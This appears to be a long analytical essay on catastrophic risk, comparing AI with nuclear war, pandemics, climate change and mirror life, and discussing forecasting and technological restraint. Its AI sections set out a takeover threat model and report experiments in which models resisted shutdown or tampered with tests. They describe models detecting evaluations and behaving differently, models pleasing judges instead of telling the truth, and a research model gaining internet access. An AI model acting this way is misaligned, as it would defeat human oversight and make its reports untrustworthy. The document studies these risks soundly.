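Obesity belongs on the same list as nuclear war because the commission measured threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. A person who dies thirty years early loses thirty, and a person who lives for ten years with an illness that takes away a fifth of their health loses two. Covid-19 caused about 500 million DALYs. By Dockrill's account, each of the fifteen threats could cause more than a billion *avoidable* DALYs between 2025 and 2100, measured as the gap between the best and worst futures the commission modelled.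 Anderson, however, quotes a co-chair, Natalia Kanem, describing the billion as each threat's forecast total.

Obesity has the largest avoidable burden, at 23.1 billion, or about 46 Covid-19 pandemics. The burdens overlap, since one person can be obese, poor and a smoker, so they can't be added together.

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) suit diseases better than extinction. If everyone alive died and lost forty healthy years on average, the loss would be about 320 billion DALYs. A 0.4 percent chance of that is an expected loss of about 1.3 billion, barely above the commission's threshold and far below the figure for obesity. A 3 percent chance is an expected loss of about 10 billion. Neither figure includes people who would have been born later, or humanity's lost potential. The commission put its two extinction threats in a separate category.

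The commission was inconsistent in its reasons for leaving dangers out. It excluded asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are very unlikely to end humanity before 2100, and geologists and astronomers have good evidence for that. It excluded mirror life, the synthetic microbes that worried the *Bulletin*'s board, because nobody has made any and Dockrill reports that the commission thought it too early to quantify the danger. The other co-chair gave the same reason in an interview that CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME* summarises. But nobody has measured the chance of extinction from AI either. The commission accepted forecasters' guesses for AI but not for mirror life, so the absence of mirror life from the list is not evidence that it is safe.

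The AI figures also fit the commission's category only loosely. The tournament's question covered extinction from any AI cause, including systems that act against their makers, whereas the commission's category is people using AI maliciously.

### A much smaller catastrophe

A survey published in June 2026 seems far more alarming. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI over the five years from late 2025. They used the Delphi method. Over three rounds, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasons and revised their answers. If companies and governments carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest figure in the published top five was 21.5 percent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such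 as deception or weapons design. With practical safety measures in place, the experts still put five risks above 10 percent and all 24 above 5 percent.

"Catastrophic" here meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage. A million deaths would be about one in every 8,000 people alive. Covid-19 killed several times that many, and Hurricane Katrina alone did more than $100 billion in damage. A person could therefore expect such an event within five years and, without contradiction, put the chance of extinction this century below 1 percent.

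The category also includes much worse outcomes, because the survey's scale counted a global collapse of democracy or an authoritarian lock-in as catastrophic. A permanent lock-in could be an existential catastrophe without killing anyone. One expert may have pictured an expensive cyberattack and another a worldwide dictatorship, so the average of their answers does not describe either outcome.

Saeri and colleagues recognise this problem and describe the results as a summary of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies. The 24 risks also overlap. For example, an AI-designed pathogen could count under two or three headings. The probabilities therefore can't be combined as if the risks were independent, which would turn eighteen chances of 10 percent into an 85 percent chance of at least one catastrophe.

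Statements by prominent individuals need the same care. Anderson reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. That estimate is directly comparable with the tournament's, and it is more than three times what the AI specialists gave for a period almost eight times as long. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave a 25 percent chance that things would go "really, really badly", but that could include much milder outcomes.

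### Which forecasters to trust

The obvious way to judge the forecasters is to compare their records so far. By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, and superforecasters had done badly on AI. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Across this and three other AI tests, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts gave them 24.6 percent.

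Experts were less accurate than superforecasters about climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to remove 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, almost twice the superforecasters' figure and sixty times the actual amount. Experts had expected faster change than superforecasters in AI too, but that made their AI forecasts more accurate. Across all the questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant difference in accuracy between the two groups.

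AI has recently progressed faster than most forecasters expected. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and then only slightly. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved mathematical problem of the stature of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Todd himself had given AI a 7 percent chance of doing so by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 percent by September.

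These failures are a good reason to distrust superforecasters on the speed of AI progress. But the failures are weaker evidence than the same number of independent failures would be, because a single unexpected improvement in AI raises its scores on many tests at once. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Rapid AI progress doesn't settle who is right about extinction, because it is only one step on the way there. Very capable AI would also have to escape human control or be used by people intent on murder, and then succeed in killing everyone. In 2022 superforecasters gave about a 75 percent chance that, by 2100, Bostrom would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. If they had been certain of this and changed nothing else, their estimate of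 the extinction risk from AI would have risen only from 0.4 percent to about 0.5 percent. They were optimistic mainly because they thought the later steps were unlikely, and mathematics tests don't measure those steps.

Faster progress could also make those later steps more likely, since it leaves less time to learn how to control the systems. That is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate, but it doesn't determine by how much. The estimate is also old, because the tournament closed at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The commission's 2026 report therefore used forecasts that most participants had made before they ever talked to a capable chatbot.

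The organisers tested whether short-term accuracy was correlated with beliefs about long-term risks, and all the correlations were close to zero. One reason may be that forecasters can score well on short-term questions for years by expecting the world to go on as before, which is of little use for judging the risk of a catastrophe. Taleb's example is a turkey that expects to be fed each day until it is killed. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

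AI forecasters have the same limitation. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs in a summer 2026 contest, but by a margin too small to distinguish from chance. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, thinks researchers now need to learn how much worse the programs do on less traditional questions, of which extinction is an extreme example.

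Even waiting until 2100 would barely help to show which forecasts are better. If one forecaster puts the chance of extinction by then at 0.4 percent and another puts it at 3 percent, they give survival probabilities of 99.6 and 97 percent. If humanity survives, the evidence will therefore favour the first forecaster by only 1.03 to 1. It would take about a hundred separate questions of this kind, all resolved without a catastrophe, to raise that ratio to 14 to 1.

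Ord, the superforecasters and the experts agree more about how the risks rank than about how large they are. All put AI well above nuclear war, and nuclear war well above asteroids and volcanoes. Their agreement somewhat supports this ranking, but less than three independent findings would, because many of these people had read the same books and heard the same arguments.

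## Where AI stands among the other dangers

The rankings by Ord and the tournament's forecasters list each danger separately, but AI may not fit under a single entry. It would be a hazard in its own right if a system more capable than people pursued goals that nobody intended. It would be a risk multiplier if it made nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely. It would be an accumulative risk if many smaller harms built up until societies could no longer recover. All three could be true at once, but they call for different policies, some of which conflict.

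Part of the disagreement is about whether people or AI systems are the ones acting. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), which grew out of workshops with more than 300 people, sorts opinion into three camps. In the "mirage" view, AI is mostly hype, and only people act. In the "normal technology" view, which Narayanan and Kapoor hold, people and institutions act with AI as a tool. In the "autonomous power" view, AI systems may become actors themselves. The mirage view assumes that the limits of current systems will last, which is hard to defend given how quickly AI has improved.

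### A system with goals of its own

The argument that AI could end humanity by itself has five steps:

1. Companies build systems that are more capable than people and can act for long periods without instructions.
2. Training leaves such a system with goals its makers did not intend.
3. The system tries to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.
4. People fail to notice in time, or fail to stop it.
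5. Humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future.

The case for expecting superhuman AI rests on how fast AI is improving, especially at programming. AI that writes software can also help build the next AI, which could speed up progress further. The main evidence against it is that current systems are unreliable. They can solve a hard problem once and fail on a close variant, and their accuracy on tests can rise while their consistency improves much less. Unreliability matters more in long plans, because errors accumulate. A system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and can't repair its mistakes, would complete a 100-step plan only 37 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would succeed 90 percent of the time. Unreliability therefore limits what AI can do alone, but a fairly small improvement in reliability could remove much of that limit.

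AI systems could develop unintended goals because developers can't measure exactly what they want. Developers instead reward something close to it, such as high ratings from human judges, and a system may learn to please the judges instead of telling the truth. AI systems do exploit flawed measures, but a system that cheats on a task may have no goal beyond that task. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. If so, a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically be good, though the thesis doesn't show that bad goals are likely.

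The other idea is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals lead to similar intermediate steps. Suppose a very capable system is told to move as many containers as possible through a port. It can't move any if the staff switch it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even if it has no fear of death. In controlled experiments, models with broad goals and a chance to disobey have tampered with tests or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these set-ups were artificial and practically invited such behaviour, and that a model's ability to do something doesn't show it is likely to do it in ordinary use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also stresses that a capable system need not seek power, since that depends on its objective and its constraints. These are fair points, but rare behaviour matters more as use grows, because something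 that happens in one task out of a million would still happen a thousand times in a billion tasks.

Tests have become a weaker safeguard because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Suppose one model in ten has dangerous goals, a test exposes 80 percent of them, and safe models always pass. A model that passes then has about a 2 percent chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models recognise the test three times out of four and behave well whenever they do, the test exposes only 20 percent of them, and a model that passes has about an 8 percent chance of being dangerous.

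The Federation of American Scientists compares a powerful AI system with a disloyal employee, who is dangerous because he already has passwords and knows how the organisation works. A bank can guard against such employees without knowing who they are by requiring two people to approve every large transfer. Companies can restrict an AI system's access in the same way, but the restrictions make it less useful, and a company in a hurry will be tempted to drop them.

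Even a complete loss of control would not automatically kill everyone. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step from failure to catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that people live in many different places and could adapt. A hostile system would also depend at first on power stations and chip factories that people run, so killing them early would be self-defeating. That protection would weaken as machines took over the work. Unlike a famine or a financial crash, which tends to weaken as trade and travel stop, a hostile system could search for survivors. Nobody has direct evidence about the step from loss of control to extinction, and the superforecasters' optimism rested largely on their view of it.

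### More chances for a nuclear war

AI could also endanger humanity without matching human intelligence. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that AI's existing effects could make other catastrophes more likely. It compares AI to a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity directly but would push countries to build and use more dangerous weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (2026) applies the same idea to nuclear, biological and cyber risks, whose speed and scale AI is changing.

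Nuclear war is the clearest case because officers may have only a few minutes to judge whether an attack is real. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system wrongly reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. If a warning system gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000 and a real attack happens on one day in a million, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. An officer who knows this will look for other evidence, but one who has heard that the system is "99.99 percent accurate" may not. People under time pressure tend to defer to machines that seem more capable than they are, a habit known as automation bias.

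Garcia (2026), writing in the Global Challenges Foundation's report *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, regards the use of AI in nuclear command as the gravest danger from military AI. She expects it to make false alarms more likely and leave leaders less time for judgement. It could also make a state less confident that its forces would survive a first strike, moving the world closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the head of US Strategic Command has said that a human will always make the final decision, but that AI could conceivably be part of the systems that advise on it. If that person sees only an AI's summary, they have less control over the decision than the statement implies.

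Rivals can't easily check such promises either. Satellites can photograph a missile silo but not the software that advises a general, so governments may assume the worst about each other. Their beliefs about a rival's AI may then matter more than its actual abilities. If leaders thought a rival was about to gain a permanent lead, they might attack its data centres.

The evidence for all this is thin. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that there are few if any real cases of AI supporting decisions in a nuclear crisis. Faster analysis could also help by giving leaders more time to think. If AI did ten minutes of checking in one minute, they would gain nine minutes, unless they used the time to launch sooner. The effect therefore depends on military rules as much as on the software.

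### Pathogens, power grids and public information

AI matters to the risk of engineered pandemics mainly because it gives more people access to expert knowledge. Bostrom thought that more than 8,000 people might be willing to destroy civilisation. If one in 10,000 of them had the necessary skill, there would probably be one such person or none. If AI raised the proportion to one in a thousand, there would be about eight. An attacker would still need materials and practical laboratory experience, and good answers to virology questions don't show that a model can help someone do the work. The Federation of American Scientists is also concerned that attackers who worked faster could outpace the people who detect outbreaks and trace their origin.

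Attacks on infrastructure already spread in ways their makers can't control. In 2017, for example, the NotPetya malware did damage far beyond its original target. AI makes such attacks easier by helping less skilled people find weaknesses across large networks. AI systems also need electricity and fast connections, so an attack on a power grid could disable the AI that a government was using to respond. If many institutions relied on the same model, one flaw could affect them all at once.

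According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, AI also has a slower effect on every danger, because AI-generated falsehoods make it harder for societies to agree on what is happening and therefore to act on nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. A blackout or a flood of fake videos is unlikely to end humanity, but either could happen during a worse crisis.

This account does not depend on a superhuman machine, so it is easier to believe than a takeover. But AI multiplies defences too. Programs that find software flaws can help repair them, and better predictions of protein structures can help people design vaccines. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen chose not to estimate the net effect, and nobody has measured it since. The effect also depends on the size of the risk that AI multiplies. By Ord's estimates, doubling the risk from nuclear war would add only a tenth of a percentage point to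 the total risk for the century, while doubling the risk from engineered pandemics would add more than three points. On those figures, biology deserves more attention than it usually gets in discussions of military AI.

### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

An AI takeover and a nuclear war are both *decisive* risks in Kasirzadeh's terms, in which an abrupt, large event ends humanity or its prospects. She contrasts these with *accumulative* risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken societies until some trigger causes a collapse from which they can't recover. A decisive AI catastrophe comes from a single superintelligent system whose influence extends everywhere, while an accumulative one comes from many sources that each damage a few institutions and worsen the damage elsewhere.

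Her "perfect storm MISTER" scenario is set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then convincing fakes have made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through hacked household devices, and governments watch nearly everyone. Automation has eliminated almost 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 percent hold more than 70 percent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer believe any official source. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they slide into wars.

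Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. But the pandemic showed how fast harm can spread, and it offers little evidence about whether that harm would be permanent. The scenario also fits her hypothesis awkwardly, because a simultaneous attack on three continents is a large trigger that would be a disaster even for healthy societies. Most of the deaths would probably come from the wars at the end.

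The scenario is more convincing as an account of lost resilience. A society with trusted officials and savings could probably restore electricity and calm unrest, but each earlier harm in the story removes some of that ability. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that regulators should look for thresholds and warning signs, but she doesn't say where the thresholds lie, so a regulator can't yet tell whether a country is close to one.

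### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how companies that replace people with AI could outcompete those that refuse. The risk it describes does not require a final collapse. Kulveit and colleagues first ask why institutions serve people at all. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy and, less obviously, because economies and states have always needed human work. Workers receive about 60 percent of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People can buy coffee because they earn money by doing something useful to others.

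If AI did that work better and more cheaply, people would lose their wages and their bargaining power, because a strike has no force against an employer who doesn't need the strikers. A government funded by income tax needs healthy, educated citizens, but if it were funded by taxes on AI companies instead, it would have much less reason to care what citizens wanted. The process could begin early, because fewer people will train for an occupation once they expect machines to take it over, and employers will then need the machines.

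People might not notice their share of spending shrinking, because they could grow richer throughout. Suppose people control 90 percent of spending and AI systems control 10 percent. If people's spending grows by 2 percent a year and the AI systems' spending by 10 percent, people will be about 2.7 times richer after fifty years but will control only about 17 percent of the total. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford even necessities. Either form would be a lock-in if people could no longer reverse it.

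Countries that live on oil offer a partial test of the argument. As expected, many of their governments give citizens little say, but Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a government's new source of income if they exist beforehand, although the comparison is imperfect because Norway still needed its workers.

### Whether people would resist

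Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these gradual scenarios leave out society's reactions. In his reading, Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe feedback that worsens the harm but ignore feedback that would slow the harm. People fight back when a technology threatens their livelihood. The Luddites, English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI. Countries also differ, so Europe's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy might produce different results from the American market.

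Jedlička thinks society could react to superhuman AI before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity", a point at which fear or hope about the technology becomes strong enough to redirect its development. Predicting superintelligence could then prevent it, much as Jonah's warning saved Nineveh.

He is right that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely. The historical cases give weaker support to the idea that resistance would work. The Luddites failed to stop the spread of machines. The Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI, but they had leverage because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues predict that this kind of leverage will shrink, so a successful strike in 2023 doesn't tell us much about a strike in 2040. The critique is stronger against their claim that disempowerment would be global. If even one large country kept people in charge and remained competitive,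 others could copy it.

Resistance also might not make the world safer. Jedlička thinks a conflict may emerge between people who depend on AI and people who have lost their livelihoods to it, though he leaves open whether it would be violent. A violent conflict could trigger the collapse Kasirzadeh describes. Jedlička accepts that some paths may still end in disempowerment. His argument therefore makes the future harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the total risk is lower.

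### AI beside the older dangers

| | AI | Nuclear weapons | Engineered pathogens | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few rich companies at the frontier; many people can run weaker models | States with enriched uranium or plutonium | Skilled laboratories; the knowledge barrier is falling | Everyone who burns fuel, a few large countries most of all |
| How visible it is | Data centres are easy to see; abilities and goals are not | Silos and tests are fairly easy to see | A small laboratory is easy to miss | Scientists measure it closely |
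| Who profits | Developers, investors and many users | Arms makers; governments gain security or status | Almost nobody gains from a release, though related research has medical value | Fuel companies and users of cheap energy |
| How fast it changes | Within months | Over years or decades | Research tools change within years; an outbreak grows within weeks | Over decades |
| Whether it can act by itself | Yes, increasingly, and it can choose its own steps | No, though an accident could start a launch | It spreads and evolves without a plan | No, though warming can feed on itself |
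| Whether it can help against other dangers | Yes, with vaccines, repairs to software and early warning | Slightly, for example against an asteroid | Slightly, through research on vaccines | No |

AI is unusual because it combines profitability with the abilities to spread by itself and make plans. Fossil fuels are also profitable and pathogens also spread by themselves, but neither can plan. Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, contrasts nuclear weapons, a sudden breakthrough in the hands of a few powerful actors, with climate change, which accumulates from the small effects of everyone's choices. AI has features of both, since a few companies build the most capable systems, while the effects on work and trust come from millions of ordinary decisions to use them.

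Restraint is harder to justify for AI than for nuclear weapons, which offer little except deterrence. AI is useful against other dangers, so giving it up might mean that vaccines arrive more slowly in the next pandemic.

### Different remedies

If the main danger is a system with its own goals, governments should concentrate on the few companies that could build one. Kasirzadeh suggests international monitoring and emergency procedures like those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Companies would also have to restrict what their systems can access and keep a reliable way to stop them.

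If AI mainly multiplies other dangers, much of the work of reducing risk lies outside AI. Nuclear-armed states can keep AI out of launch decisions and adopt procedures that give leaders more time. Health agencies can detect outbreaks better, and grid operators can keep manual controls. These measures would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. The Federation of American Scientists also proposes delaying wide access to abilities that favour attackers and giving defenders a head start.

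For accumulative risk, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of regulators who watch different sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do with banks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) proposes mainly social remedies, which involve managing how AI enters society and making sure people can still meet their needs. Kulveit and colleagues warn that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough, because obedient systems could still replace everyone else.

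These remedies can work against one another. If a government licensed only three companies to build advanced AI, it could inspect them closely, which would help against a runaway system. But the economy would then depend on those companies, and their owners would gain great political power. Giving everyone free copies of the AI would spread that power, but attackers would get copies too. Better testing and more government expertise avoid most of this conflict, and the Federation of American Scientists thinks people in several camps could support them. The remedies also differ in timing. Inspectors may be able to wait for evidence that a particular system is dangerous, but workers and voters who want a lasting say over AI have the most leverage while companies and governments still need them.

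## Whether a society can refuse or delay a technology

Licensing AI companies or keeping AI out of missile launches makes sense only if people can choose what to build and when. Technological determinists doubt that they can. In the strongest version of their view, technology develops by its own logic and then shapes society to fit. A milder version is that someone will eventually build whatever is possible and useful, however many others refuse. Critics answer that laws, money and norms determine what people build.

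### The completion conjecture

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated the milder version precisely as the "technological completion conjecture". According to this conjecture, people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology" unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases. It covers broad capabilities, such as flight, rather than every possible machine. It does not specify when people will obtain a capability or whether they will use it. Bostrom argues that general progress makes neglected inventions easier, until even a tiny effort would be enough to complete them.

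He also names two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to reach. Or people might be able to reach it but never do so, even though research continued elsewhere.

Sandberg supports the conjecture in *Differential Technology Development* with examples of old ideas that people later carried out. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Such cases are weak evidence because people remember the ideas that succeeded and forget most of the others.

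The "unilateralist's curse" is a better argument. It applies when one actor's decision is enough to affect everyone. Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, and each laboratory able to perform it has an independent 1 percent chance of mistakenly judging it worthwhile. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 10 percent with ten laboratories and about 95 percent with 300, even if nobody means any harm. Laboratories can lower these odds by comparing their reasoning before they act.

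In a 1955 article that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that technologies are so intertwined that a society could hold back a dangerous one only by ending all technological progress. He expected any secrecy to last "perhaps half a decade". He was right that the basic nuclear secrets would get out, but only nine states have nuclear weapons today, because the materials are hard to make and, as Sandberg adds, because political pressure has discouraged others.

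The conjecture could therefore be true even if people often succeed in restraining technology. They might delay a dangerous capability for a century, which could be long enough to build a defence.

### Technologies that come with a political order

Efficiency does not always decide what people build. Winner (1980), in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, describes a Chicago factory whose owner, Cyrus McCormick II, spent about $500,000 on new moulding machines in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings than the old process and cost more to run, but McCormick bought them to get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. Three years later the union was gone, and he abandoned the machines.

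Winner, an American political theorist, agreed that social forces shape technology, but he objected to the conclusion that the technology itself doesn't matter. He argued that some technologies are "inherently political". The strong version of this claim is that a technology requires a particular arrangement of power to work, while the weak version is that it is only strongly compatible with one. When advocates of solar power said that rooftop panels suit local self-government, they were making the weak claim, because a dictatorship can use solar panels too.

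The atomic bomb is Winner's clearest example of the strong version. Because the bomb is so lethal, even a democracy that owns one needs a centralised, rigid chain of command, closed to anything that might make the weapon's use unpredictable. Democracies therefore have to stop the habits of nuclear command from spreading to the rest of their politics.

The bomb makes a strict command hierarchy prudent, but people still have to create it. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg reports that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. This is consistent with Winner's argument, which describes a practical necessity rather than a logical one. A state can own nuclear weapons without strict control, but it then runs a much greater risk of an unauthorised launch.

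Some technologies also put pressure on the society around them. When Winner was writing, engineers were considering plutonium from used nuclear fuel as a fuel for power stations. Because someone might steal it to make a weapon, governments could feel justified in using wiretaps, informers and background checks on ordinary citizens. A person who values civil liberties could reject plutonium fuel for that reason, even if it were cheap and caused no accidents.

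Winner thought people have the most freedom to choose when a technology is new, before they have invested money and formed habits around it. But that is also when they know least about its effects. Sandberg calls this problem the Collingridge dilemma, after the writer David Collingridge.

### Delaying the dangerous and hastening the protective

Differential technological development aims to change the order in which inventions arrive, since people may be unable to stop an invention permanently. Speeding up all research shortens the dangerous gap between a weapon and the defence against it, but this policy both delays the weapon and speeds up the defence. Delaying the weapon by four years and bringing the defence forward by four would cut a ten-year gap to two years. If each year is equally dangerous, the risk would fall by about four-fifths.

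Bostrom (2019) would discourage research on using lasers to enrich uranium, because it could let countries make bomb material in smaller plants that use less energy. Slightly cheaper nuclear power would hardly make up for that. He would speed up work on better monitoring of disease outbreaks.

Sandberg, who developed the idea further with Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, puts more weight on acceleration than on delay. One reason is that the unilateralist's curse then works in reverse. Preventing a dangerous project requires everyone to hold back, but a single funder can pay for a protective one even if all the others wrongly reject it. Acceleration can also build on itself. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 percent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by nearly 90 percent. Such price drops help a substitute replace a harmful technology without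 a ban.

The policy depends on telling dangerous technologies from protective ones. This is easiest when the danger follows from a defining feature. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary explosives, because nuclear reactions release far more energy than chemical ones. Telling them apart is also easier when a technology improves gradually or spreads slowly, since people can study its early effects. For example, cryptographers know that quantum computers could break most current encryption, so they are developing replacements in advance.

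Experts have also made serious mistakes. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s, Soviet censors saw no military value in the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber.

Technologies with many uses are the hardest to classify. AI safety researchers helped develop training from human feedback so that AI systems would do what people wanted. The same method also made chatbots far more useful and attracted investment in more powerful ones. People still disagree about how much each effect matters, and therefore about whether the method counts as protective.

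### What waiting is worth

When nobody can tell whether a technology is dangerous, a delay may still be worthwhile if people learn something in the meantime. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a technology is safe and would bring benefits of 10 a year for ten years, and a 20 percent chance that it would do irreversible damage of 300. These are the expected values of four policies:

| Policy | Expected value |
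|---|---|
| Full use at once | 20 |
| Wait a year and learn nothing, then use it fully | 12 |
| Wait a year and learn the truth, then use it only if it is safe | 72 |
| Use it at a tenth of full scale for a year and learn the truth, then expand only if it is safe | About 67 |

Waiting is best if the danger will become clear with time alone, but a small trial is best if people can discover it only by using the technology. A delay is a loss if nobody learns anything or builds protection during it.

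Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, analyse a more general version of this problem, in which a company cares less than the public does about possible harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may scale up in each period and is adjusted as evidence comes in. Under their assumptions, this policy gives the public the best guaranteed result, whatever the company privately learns. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would have no reason to abandon later. But the model has one company and a regulator able to enforce the cap, whereas rival states have no such regulator.

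A small trial is also useful only if it does limited damage. That assumption fails for an organism that can multiply.

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each main building block. A mirror bacterium would consist of the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise or destroy it.

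In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror life, including several who had previously worked toward it. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes them as saying they could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species", including humans.

Support for restraint has grown since then. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a German government advisory committee on biological safety examined the analysis and supported its main findings. Hundreds of scientists, ethicists and officials backed safeguards at meetings in California and Paris. *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that those who issued the warning believe nobody is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria.

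Formal rules are weaker. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous, and a footnote in the policy (ASPR, 2026) counts creating mirror organisms as such research. The CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy does not ban privately funded work. No government had passed a law against mirror-life research by September, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

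Experts also disagree about whether to have such a law yet. *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025) reports a survey that asked professionals who might conduct or regulate the research whether to prohibit work aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage. 27 percent said yes, 31 percent said no and 42 percent were unsure. One difficulty is deciding what to prohibit. Individual mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but some of the chemistry used to make them would also help someone build a whole mirror cell. Broad rules can also stop valuable work. Huxiu reports that about half of the 40 projects that the US government suspended in 2025, in its wider campaign against dangerous pathogen research, concerned tuberculosis.

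There is still time to settle these questions. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, thinks scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that governments cannot wait until the first mirror organism exists and then adapt, because it might already be impossible to contain by then. They want the United States to promise never to make one, even if it suspects that another country is trying.

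A country would give up little by making that promise, because releasing mirror bacteria would endanger it as well. In the racing game, a state holds back without a treaty when its own expected loss is larger than its gain. This incentive does not restrain people who do not believe the warning or who think they could control the organism as a weapon. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend open research and shared risk assessments, especially with China. Secrecy would make it harder to correct these mistaken beliefs and might make rivals suspect a weapons programme.

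### Edited embryos

Germline editing makes changes to the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, which the resulting person can pass on to their children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to use the technique to start a pregnancy until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited in the hope of making them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several foreign scientists knew of his plans beforehand and did not stop him.

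The norm did not prevent the experiment, but it held afterward. Scientists around the world condemned He, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In the seven years after his announcement, nobody else publicly reported such a birth. Low demand helped, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can already have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. That may be changing, as American start-ups were raising money in 2025 to research embryo editing, which gives investors a reason to want looser rules.

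The norm against germline editing can still count as a success even though He Jiankui broke it, because his experiment endangered three children and not the world. With mirror life, a single violation might be enough to cause a global disaster.

### The AI pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An 11-day pause at one company does little to slow AI development worldwide, but it can give staff time to repair a known weakness.

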